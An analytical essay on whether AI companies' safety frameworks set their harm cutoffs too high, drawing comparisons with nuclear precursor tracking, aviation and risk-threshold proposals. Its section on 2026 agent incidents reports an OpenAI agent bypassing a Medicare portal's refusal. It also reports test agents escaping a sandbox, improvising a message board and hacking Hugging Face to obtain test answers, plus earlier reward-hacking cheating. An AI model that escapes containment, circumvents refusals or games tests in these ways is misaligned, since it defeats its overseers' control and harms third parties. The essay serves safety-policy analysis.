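The NRC screens out about 85% of the reports it receives from plants. Each year, reviewers at a national laboratory fully examine roughly 100 to 200 reports and compare them with a list of criteria, mostly complications during a shutdown or failures of safety equipment. A worker's broken leg would meet none of the criteria, no matter how many workers broke their legs. The NRC's cutoff is therefore also strict, but it applies to the worst outcome an event could have led to, whereas the AI companies' cutoffs apply to the harm in a threat model and do not require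 the companies to score actual events.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 resemble precursors to severe harms. Both involved agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it was refused some information by a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got round the refusal and reached files it had no permission to see, including aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Other Australian breaches have done far more damage, including one at an electronic prescription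 service in 2024 that exposed the information of about 12.9 million people (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out, communicated through a message board they had improvised, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained full control of one Hugging Face server, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Others refused to take part, and a few interfered with the data transfer.

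The agents were only trying to solve the test's tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Some agents kept going after they had the answer because they wrongly believed that the scoring system also checked how they had found it. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

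Neither company reported any deaths or injuries, and OpenAI said its customers' data and its services were unaffected. Hugging Face must have spent money on the clean-up, but almost certainly far less than $1 billion. The actual harm from both incidents was therefore far below every numerical cutoff, including the 50-person figure in the state laws.

Cybersecurity, the ability involved, is one of the Tracked Categories in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as "High". Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several specialists who thought the break-in showed "Critical" ability, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, added that the definition was vague enough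 for OpenAI to dispute this. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about it. OpenAI does not seem to have rated the July model "Critical", since Astra was later the first model to receive that rating.

The incident also weakened an earlier argument by OpenAI. In February, critics said the company had skipped safeguards its framework required for another model rated High, and OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The July agents reportedly worked independently for days.

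### Near misses and lesser harms

OpenAI had its own smaller warnings before July. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant they were. Staff rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs, and OpenAI agrees that some should have led to an earlier response. Nobody was hurt in May, so a company that recorded only actual harm would have missed these warnings.

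An analyst using the NRC's method would estimate how likely severe harm was, given the July break-in. At least three more things would have had to happen: the agents reaching a target on which many lives or a great deal of money depended, their actions disrupting it, and staff stopping them too late. If experts put the chance of each between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the product lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. On the nuclear scale, the break-in could therefore rank anywhere from a significant precursor to an event a thousand times too unlikely to count as a precursor at all.

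The NRC can do better because it has a risk model of each plant and decades of data on how often valves and generators fail. Nothing comparable exists for AI agents, though OpenAI has begun to produce some of the figures. In a test it built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, with the largest reduction more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

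The event was useful even without a good probability estimate. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI made these expensive changes after an incident that injured nobody, while it was also rewriting its framework.

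The two incidents give a strong reason to track near misses (events that do little harm but come close to causing severe harm) and a much weaker reason to track common lesser harms such as fraud or bad medical advice. A company could adopt the whole precursor method, keep its cutoff at thousands of deaths and still ignore a fault that kills 40 people a year one at a time, because that fault would not lead to a larger disaster. Anyone who wants the company to deal with those 40 deaths has to argue that they matter in themselves.

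Some common harms may still share a cause with severe ones. The flattering GPT-4o had learned to seek users' approval, and the July agents broke the rules of a test to score well on it. OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar cheating in an earlier run. For both the flattery and the cheating, training rewarded a measure that differed from what the company wanted. If that is a common cause, flattery in an ordinary chatbot could be an early, easily observed sign of a problem that becomes dangerous in a more capable agent. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that a company that measured flattery carefully in 2025 would have been better prepared for July 2026. Without such evidence, the link has the same weakness as Heinrich's ratio.

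Finding warnings also depends on who is allowed to look for them. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the events of May and June. The NRC gives its precursor programme some independence from the staff who license reactors, and NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* offers a public database of every precursor since the programme began.

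OpenAI identified the Australian case in a review that it began after the Hugging Face break-in, so the smaller event became known only because of the larger one. The company notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent entered the portal. The government's own systems had not detected the entry. An American nuclear plant generally has 60 days after discovering a reportable event to send the NRC a written report, even if nobody was hurt.

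## The arguments for and against a high cutoff

Supporters of a high severity cutoff say that a few enormous disasters could do more harm than all the lesser harms together, and that nobody could undo those disasters. They also say that a company can keep a few strict promises more easily than many. Safety engineers answer that a company has to look for hazards before it can know how bad they are, and that it shouldn't choose for itself which deaths to consider.

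### Whether rare disasters make up most of the harm

Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event causes a loss greater than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss counted and α controls how quickly large events become rare. Events ten times as large are a tenth as common if α is 1 and a hundredth as common if α is 2.

To find how much of the expected loss comes from events above a cutoff T, one multiplies each loss x by its probability density, αm^α/x^(α+1), and integrates from T upwards. The result is αm^αT^(1−α)/(α−1). Integrating from m instead gives the whole expected loss, αm/(α−1). Dividing the first by the second gives a short formula, which holds if α is greater than 1:

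Share of expected loss above T = (T/m)^(1−α)

Suppose that the smallest harm is one death and the cutoff is 1,000 deaths, so that T/m is 1,000.

| α | Share of events above the cutoff | Share of expected deaths above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |

If deaths per event follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.1, a company could cover half of all expected deaths by preparing only for the largest one in 2,000 events, which is a strong argument for concentrating on the largest. With an exponent of 1.5, the same cutoff would miss 97% of expected deaths.

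A low α also makes past records misleading. If α is 1.1 and a safety agency has recorded 1,000 events, there is a 61% chance that none of them was above the cutoff, even though events above it account for half of the expected deaths. This is the best reply to anyone who compares the thousands of known victims of ordinary AI harms with the absence of any from AI-assisted pandemics.

Estimates of α for real disasters vary a good deal:

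- **Wars.** Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. His result corresponds to an α of about 0.5 for wars with more than roughly 7,000 battle deaths.
- **Epidemics.** Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), used records covering about 2,500 years and also put α below 1.
- **Terrorism.** Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), got a value of about 1.4 for deaths in the deadlier attacks. At that value, 6% of expected deaths would come from events more than 1,000 times the minimum.
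- **Cyber losses.** Maillart and Sornette, in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), estimated about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a breach. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Hype and heavy tails* (2016), concluded that breach sizes fit a log-normal distribution better, which makes enormous breaches less likely. Neither result measures money, and the cost per record tends to fall as breaches get larger.

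If α is 1 or less, the formula no longer works, because the average loss is infinite. In practice, the world's population limits the number of deaths. With Clauset's value for wars and a maximum of 8 billion deaths, about 96% of expected deaths come from wars more than 1,000 times the minimum size. With a maximum of 100 million deaths, the share is 72%. These large wars account for most expected deaths in both cases, but the exact share depends on an assumption about wars larger than any that have happened.

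The argument is strong for pandemics and wars, then, but weaker for terrorism, which is closer to many of the companies' threat models. Nobody has enough data to estimate α for harms from AI. An AI model could also change the distribution. One that mostly helped fraudsters would add many small losses, while one that helped people engineer pathogens would make the largest disasters more likely. Even at an α of 1.1, half of the expected loss lies below the cutoff, so a heavy tail doesn't justify ignoring smaller events, though it does justify giving the worst ones extra attention.

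Some prominent sceptics of AI extinction accept part of this argument. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from AI as Normal Technology, agrees that governments spend far too little on preparing for pandemics and large cyberattacks. It cites a 2019 report that warned of a pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Suppose that such a pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance each year, and that preparation would prevent only a tenth of the deaths. Preparation would then save 50,000 to 80,000 lives a year on average. If every country spent $1 to $2 per person, the total would be $8 billion to $16 billion a year, or at most $320,000 per life saved.

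The same writers reject extending this reasoning to human extinction by AI, and see AI as amplifying risks society already faces. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a related complaint and asks people to examine the routes to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise estimates. The article claims no expertise in AI, but its point applies directly to α, because a small change in an exponent nobody has measured can turn a 3% share into a 50% one.

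Another version of the argument concerns permanence instead of size. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) distinguishes ordinary risks from existential ones, which could permanently limit humanity's potential, and concludes that developers of systems with existential risks need to keep adding "nines" of reliability. Adding a nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, means a tenth as many failures. This is a good reason for exceptional care about extinction, but it can't justify a cutoff at thousands of deaths, because humanity would recover from a disaster that killed 5,000 people, as it would from one that killed 500.

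### Harm that nobody can undo

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out the companies' common reasoning in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model does more than provide an alternative to existing tools, such as search engines, that work about as well.
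- **Severity and scale.** The harm could be catastrophic, which the forum describes as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable route to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible once it starts, typically without enough warning for the developer to react.

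The fourth feature supports the idea that a company should prevent some harms before release and can correct others afterwards. A company can retrain a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't recall a virus. The argument assumes that someone notices the frequent harms and fixes them.

Companies' record of correcting lesser harms is mixed so far. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but X's restrictions may not have stopped Grok from producing sexualised images. When a scammer uses a company's tool, the company may never learn of the fraud. Nobody has measured how often or how quickly companies correct such harms.

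The number of deaths depends heavily on how quickly the company finds and corrects a fault. Suppose that a fault kills 40 people a year, one at a time. If the company notices it in a week and corrects it a day later, the expected toll is less than one death. If the company takes two years to notice it and another six months to correct it, about 100 people die. Deaths from wrong drug doses would probably be closer to the second case, since a doctor may not know that the patient asked a chatbot. The company has to look for the harm to shorten the delay, and a framework with a high cutoff doesn't require it to.

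Some frequent harms can't be corrected. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep running the old version after the company releases a better one. Deaths are also irreversible, even if the company later fixes the fault.

Defenders can reply that even a slow correction limits the total harm, while an engineered pathogen could kill millions before anyone responded. That is true, and it justifies stricter tests before release for harms that can spread beyond control. But the argument depends on whether a harm can be controlled, not on its size. A company that sorted hazards only by whether it could still stop them would probably include releasing the weights of a model that gives fatal advice, and might leave out a $200 billion loss that built up slowly enough for it to intervene.

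### Attention, accountability and other rules

The Frontier Model Forum also says that many developers have broader policies for other AI risks, and that the frameworks add a layer of scrutiny for the most severe ones. It points out that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. It argues that ranking risks by severity lets a company match its resources to each risk's likelihood and impact.

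One of its examples is the UK's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The companies use similar cutoffs to decide which risks to include, but the British government uses this one to rank the risks on its list. Catastrophic is the highest of the register's five impact classes, and the register also assigns each risk a likelihood and includes many events that would kill far fewer people.

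The forum's figure for economic damage is also about a tenth of OpenAI's. An AI-enabled attack that cost $50 billion would be severe enough for a framework under the forum's description, but it would fall below the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition and would meet that definition only if it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people.

The forum warns elsewhere of "risk creep", in which several models each add a little marginal risk and together add a lot. The same reasoning could apply to many small harms from one model, but the forum doesn't apply it that way. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, says that current definitions of catastrophe overlook the combined effect of several models, as well as indirect causes.

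The strength of this defence depends partly on a company's other rules, and OpenAI's had no test for sycophancy when GPT-4o needed one. A separate process for lesser harms, with its own limits and the power to stop a release, would answer much of the criticism that a framework covers only catastrophes.

A narrow scope may still help people concentrate. Staff testing for biological weapons, cyberattacks and dozens of other problems might do all of it badly. An outsider can also check three categories more easily than thirty. But attention to catastrophes could crowd out everything else. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* describes a keynote at the NeurIPS research conference by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who thought researchers were paying too little attention to present problems such as chatbot addiction. When an audience member said these were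 already known, she replied: "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." However, an Atlantic journalist at the same conference noticed that many developers were working on tangible problems while public debate concentrated on imagined ones. Talk about catastrophe may therefore not reflect how researchers spend their time.

The claim about accountability is easier to check, and so far the evidence is against it. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the frameworks often don't link a model's abilities to their effects in the real world, so the risk thresholds are implicit in the company's response and don't rest on measurable evidence of harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, also criticises the frameworks. MIRI's *Existing Safety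 Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the companies have no adequate strategy even for catastrophic risk and that their stated mechanisms leave dangerous gaps.

Defenders of a high cutoff could fairly answer that companies would have done even worse at keeping a longer list of promises. Nobody can rule this out, because no company has tried a long list with equally strict commitments. But METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA include harms below the catastrophic level, so not every company has found a narrow scope necessary.

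### Hazards before severity

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made the engineering case before any company had a framework. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment. A system can cause such harm while doing exactly what its designers wanted. For example, a self-driving car that moves into the correct lane for a turn has met its specification, but a separate safety requirement is needed to prevent it from forcing other drivers to brake hard.

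Her method starts with a description of the conditions in which people will use a system, which engineers call its operational design domain. The assessors then work through these steps:

1. Choose one application, such as health care.
2. Go through the people involved, the parts of the system, the characteristics protected by discrimination law and the assets at stake, and list every hazard that could arise from their interaction.
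3. Rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard.
4. Choose precautions, rate the hazard again, and repeat until the remaining risk is acceptable.

In one of her examples, the training data for a skin cancer classifier include too few people with darker skin, so the classifier may miss a cancer when a clinic uses it on such a patient. Her template rates this hazard critical and probable. A company with a cutoff at thousands of deaths would probably never record it, because each mistake injures one patient.

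Khlaaf adapted her severity classes from the military standard, in which one death is catastrophic, and from a 2022 hazard analysis of code-writing models that she wrote with four OpenAI researchers. Her second-highest class includes manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm. More than a year before OpenAI published its first framework, its researchers had therefore helped develop a method that took lesser harms into account.

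Khlaaf's paper doesn't cover how to estimate likelihood, which is a large gap in her method. She says that estimating it needs new techniques, because engineers can't measure the failures of a machine-learning model as they do those of a pump or valve. A company could use her approach to list its hazards, but would have trouble ranking them. The companies have the same problem with catastrophes, for which they have even less data.

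The York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan also stress that safety engineers always begin by defining the system and its context and identifying the hazards, and only then assess, reduce and record the risks. The researchers add that the idea of harm has widened in recent years and increasingly includes some psychological harm.

One of their examples shows what a company can miss if it skips the full list. A developer trains a model on human ratings of its answers so that it refuses to help with weapons. That training can also make the model more sycophantic. In a normal safety process, the developer would have to record who accepted the added sycophancy as a remaining risk, and why. With a high cutoff, the developer would record the improvement on weapons but would not have to record the added sycophancy.

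Defenders can reply that nobody could list everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point when it contrasts AI with nuclear power, which has one clear use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) supports a broad search for hazards but concedes that listing every possible harm is intractable. It recommends a taxonomy that covers all the broad categories and leaves the specific hazards within them open, to be filled in partly from incident databases.

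Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions rather than vehicles in general. Her taxonomy has 17 application areas and eight broad groups of people, which makes 136 combinations before counting the parts of the system or protected characteristics. Assessing them all would be a lot of work, but not obviously too much for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. It is less feasible for a developer that sells access to a model and doesn't know what its customers build. But OpenAI knows a good deal about how people use ChatGPT because it runs the service.

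### Misjudging severity in advance

A cutoff requires a company to judge how bad a harm could be before it has studied the hazard in detail. Suppose a fault usually kills one person but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading through a hospital network and killing 5,000. Each fault would then cause about 6 deaths on average, 5 of them from the rare case. An analyst who looked only at the usual outcome would exclude the hazard and miss most of the harm.

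OpenAI's severity criterion reduces this problem because it depends on whether a plausible threat model leads to severe harm. The 5,000 deaths would count if someone thought of them, but people are less likely to think of them if they have already dismissed the hazard as minor.

An example from aviation is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. Faulty activations later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

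The example counts against relying on any system of severity classes, since Boeing had listed the hazard and still misjudged it. But aviation rules require some analysis of a "major" hazard and some limit on how often it occurs. An AI company's framework requires neither for a hazard below its cutoff, so a similar mistake there would leave the hazard without even this partial protection.

### A bar above any air crash

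The deadliest aviation accident, a runway collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. If an aircraft manufacturer adopted a cutoff of thousands of deaths, it could leave every accident in the history of flying out of its safety analysis. Very few industrial accidents would reach the cutoff either, though the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, would.

The Frontier Model Forum's partial answer is that aviation's safety rules deal mainly with unintentional failures, while the AI frameworks concentrate on deliberate misuse. Airport security might then be a better comparison than aircraft design. Security agencies give special attention to attacks that could kill thousands, but they also confiscate knives and guns, which usually threaten far fewer people. The forum's distinction is also less useful for OpenAI's third category, AI self-improvement, which concerns more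 than misuse.

A high cutoff makes more sense for a drastic response. It would be unreasonable to stop all development because a model might cause one death, just as nobody grounds every aircraft after a single fatal accident. Most steps in a safety process are much less burdensome. Recording a hazard, naming someone to deal with it and checking how often it occurs could have a far lower cutoff. The companies' frameworks use the same cutoff to trigger their most demanding duties and to decide which hazards to track, and the critics' case is strongest against the second use.

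### Who chooses, and who is hurt

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable, which belongs to the public. Their paper is mainly about military uses of AI, but they apply the objection to frontier safety frameworks too. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks, while representatives of the public should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now do both, including deciding how many deaths are tolerable.

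Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On the individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On the societal scale, the concern is the total harm and, in modern practice, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Starr observed that autocratic governments and armies lean towards the societal scale, while democracies use both. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that AI policy has moved towards an autocratic way of judging risk. Starr's observation doesn't prove this, since a company could choose a societal scale because it fears pandemics. But a cutoff based only on the number of victims leaves out the individual scale.

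A limit on individual risk isn't automatically stricter. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, which would allow 70,000 deaths a year among 700 million chatbot users. For a product this widely used, regulators would need to limit total deaths as well as the risk to each person.

Khlaaf and Myers West want testable limits. Engineers often use safety integrity levels, which state how often a protective function may fail when needed. Level 1 allows it to fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and level 4 between 0.001% and 0.01%. Suppose the function is to respond safely to the 1,050,000 ChatGPT users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and each needs it once. Level 1 would allow 10,500 to 105,000 failures a week, and level 4 only about 10 to 105. Khlaaf's earlier paper explains why a company couldn't easily prove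 that it had reached such a level. Still, the public could debate these figures, whereas "catastrophe" has no agreed meaning in most frameworks. Kasirzadeh finds no clear and rigorous justification for the existing numerical thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum agrees that developers shouldn't settle this alone, and says that deciding which trade-offs between risks and benefits are acceptable requires public discussion and suitable governance. It also defends focusing on grave risks by arguing that countries generally recognise them, while cultural factors may affect how people see other AI risks. That is a fair point about offensive speech or political content, but it doesn't apply to harms such as a fatal drug dose or a stolen pension.

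People outside the countries that write the rules have the least influence over them. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that international safety work mainly measures what models can do, while many Africans face harm from the way institutions use them. Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, automated welfare decisions that cannot be appealed, and medical translation that fails in untested languages. She accepts that deception and weapons deserve serious attention. Her argument also weakens the claim that frequent harms get fixed after release, because this requires institutions that can notice and remedy them, and poorer countries have fewer of these.

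Cutoffs set by elected legislators do not necessarily cover more harms than those set by companies. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois chose a cutoff of 50 deaths and serious injuries, and added conditions that exclude most ordinary chatbot harms. Having legislators set the cutoff answers the complaint that companies choose it, at least in those states, but does little to help people hurt in separate incidents.

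### Lowering the cutoff or removing it

Some of these objections would disappear if companies lowered the cutoff, and others apply to any cutoff at all.

| Objection | Which cutoffs it applies to | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has to identify hazards before judging severity | Any cutoff that determines which hazards the company looks for | List the hazards first and apply the cutoff later |
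| The company may misjudge severity | Any cutoff, but especially a high one | A lower cutoff, or a review of hazards well below it |
| Frequency doesn't count | Any cutoff above the smallest harm | Rank hazards by expected loss |
| The bar is far above those in other fields | Only a high cutoff | Lower it |
| The company chooses the limit, and the people at risk have no say | Any cutoff that a company sets for itself | Let a public body set it |

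The Pareto formula gives a rough idea of how much a lower cutoff would achieve. If the smallest harm is one death, these are the shares of expected deaths that each cutoff would leave out:

| Cutoff | α = 1.1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50 deaths | 32% | 86% | 98% |
| 10 deaths | 21% | 68% | 90% |

Lowering a policy's cutoff from 1,000 deaths to 50 would still leave out 86% of the expected deaths at an α of 1.5, and a cutoff of 10 would leave out about two-thirds. A lower cutoff helps most where the largest events dominate the loss, which is also where a high cutoff leaves out the least. Where frequent harms make up most of the loss, a company would have to account for how often they occur to include them.

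## Frameworks that also rank lesser harms

A safety framework can reserve its strictest rules for catastrophes and still cover lesser harms. Google has added a second tier for less severe harm, and several research groups have proposed limits that combine severity with probability or that cover harms spread over many incidents. Each design covers some harms below the usual cutoffs but leaves out others.

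### Google's lower tier

Most of Google's framework concerns Critical Capability Levels, the model abilities that could lead to severe harm. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is "significant but not severe". There are two so far:

- **Weapons.** The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack of this lesser size.
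- **Misalignment.** The model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

| | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Areas | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | Weapons, misalignment |
| Tests of how close a model is | Yes | Yes |
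| Alert threshold that warns in advance | Yes | None described |
| Safety case | Required | Not required |
| Recommended security for the weights | Stated for each level | None stated |
| Internal review before public release | Yes | Yes |

When a model reaches either kind of level, Google adds safeguards and estimates the risk that remains. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, what other public models can do, and how often related events have happened and how bad they were. Google therefore considers frequency only after a model has reached a level in one of the chosen areas.

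The lower tier covers less severe harm in those areas but adds no new kind of harm. Suppose a model helps someone plan a gas attack that would kill 15 people, and also helps criminals carry out ransomware attacks that cost small hospitals $2 million each. The gas attack probably belongs in the lower tier, though outsiders can't be sure, because Google gives no figure for "significant" or "severe". Ransomware has no lower tier, so Google would include these attacks only if it added them up and judged the total severe.

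Google says it may create tracked levels for other risks. These levels describe what a model is able to do, so one would be easy to write for cyberattacks but not for wrong drug doses. A model gives a wrong dose by mistake, and a more capable model may make fewer such mistakes. Flattery does not require much ability either. To include these hazards, Google would need a different trigger, such as how many people use a model or how often it makes a particular mistake.

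Google's misalignment tier comes closest to this. Google can still accept a model at the tracked level if it judges the model very unlikely to have tendencies that would make significant harm a material risk. Its decision can therefore depend on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do.

### Limits on probability and severity together

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies state how much risk they will accept in terms of likelihood and severity. Its example is a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls such a limit a risk tolerance and sets it per unit of time, for example "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year".

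The format allows any severity, so one can write a limit for a common harm as easily as for a catastrophe. Both limits in this table, and the assumptions behind the calculations, are invented.

| | Frequent harm | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | At most a 5% chance per year that wrong drug doses from the model kill 10 or more people | At most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the model's help leads to a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more |
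| Average deaths a year at the limit | 5.4 | 0.01, if each attack kills 1,000 |
| What the model may do | Give a dangerous answer to 1 in 13,500 questions about doses | Raise each group's chance of success from 1% to 1.01% |
| Size of a direct test | About 40,000 questions | More than 15 million volunteers in each of two groups |

If deaths from wrong drug doses are independent and average λ a year, the chance of 10 or more in a year is 1 − Σ e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, summed from k = 0 to 9. It reaches 5% when λ is about 5.4. Suppose that 1% of 700 million weekly users ask one question about doses each week, which makes 364 million questions a year. Suppose also that one in 100 people given a dangerously wrong answer takes that dose, and that one in 50 of those dies. There would then be one death for every 5,000 dangerous answers, so a 5% limit would allow about 27,000 such answers a year, or 1 in 13,500.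 By the rule of thumb for tests that find no failures, the company would need about 40,000 realistic questions without a dangerous answer to show that the rate is this low.

**Biological attacks.** Suppose again that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that 1 in 100 successful attacks kills 1,000 people or more. A model that raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3% adds 10 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002 such attacks a year, or one every 500 years on average. That is 200 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the model could add only a hundredth of a percentage point to each group's chance. No company could detect such a small rise in a trial, which is why the number of volunteers in the table is absurdly large.

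The common harm is therefore much easier to check against its limit, if someone can estimate how many people follow bad advice and what happens to them. The drug-dose calculation also has a weakness, because it treats the deaths as independent even though users of one model are exposed to the same faults.

Campos and colleagues explain how a company would apply such a limit in practice. The company chooses a measurable sign of danger, called a key risk indicator, and a measurable sign that a safeguard works, called a key control indicator. The limit and the level of danger together determine how strong the safeguard must be. In the drug example, if the model without safeguards gave a dangerous answer to 1 question in 1,000, a filter would have to catch about 93% of those answers. Campos and colleagues would require the company to pause development if it could not meet the target. That seems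 excessive for this hazard, since the company could instead stop the model from answering questions about doses.

Their rule for choosing hazards also covers much more than a severity cutoff would. A developer could exclude a known risk only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would have to document why. After listing the risks, the developer would give priority to the most severe and probable harms. Their worked examples are still severe harms, such as damage to critical infrastructure.

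Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about which harms such limits should cover. They think a limit on AI companies may be especially justified where one event causes large-scale harm and no business building on the model could be held responsible. But they also suggest counting first-order effects, including harm to users, and they warn against neglecting discrimination and disinformation just because these are harder to measure than deaths. Under that approach, a chatbot company would be responsible if its chatbot directly recommended a fatal dose to a user.

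Many regulators already use separate limits for the death of one person and for accidents that kill many people at once. The individual limits tend to agree, at about one in a million per year, but the limits for large accidents vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances, the UK Health and Safety Commission considered a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. The Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels were 100,000 times stricter. The hypothetical limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological attacks lies between the two British figures, but a Swiss regulator might think it far too lax.

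Putting both limits in one unit also shows the trade-off between them. The limits allow 5.4 expected deaths a year from the drug hazard but only 0.01 from the biological one, if each attack kills 1,000 people. If a typical biological attack killed a million, the same limit would allow 10 expected deaths a year, so one pair of numbers is not enough to control the largest disasters. Regulators usually set several pairs for different numbers of deaths.

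The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. A company also has an incentive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different expert about each stage of a biological attack (having the idea, acquiring the agent, multiplying it, formulating it and releasing it), so that no one knows which answer would produce the desired total. This reduces the temptation to underestimate, but errors still multiply. If all five experts put their stage at half its true probability, the final estimate would be 1/32 of the true one.

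For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then relying primarily on the capability thresholds. They also note that companies mostly consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it is to do so, which can make capability thresholds too strict. Considering likelihood could therefore loosen the rules for some catastrophes as well as extend them to common harms.

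### The Berkeley recommendations

The widest list of harms is in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper recommends thresholds in eight areas. Four of them (weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy and deception of evaluators) resemble what companies already cover. The other four include harms that usually affect people one at a time.

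| Area | Recommended threshold, in short | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | The model helps attackers outpace existing methods of obtaining sensitive information or cloning identities for fraud, or spreads misinformation that causes immediate severe harm | No amount of fraud stated |
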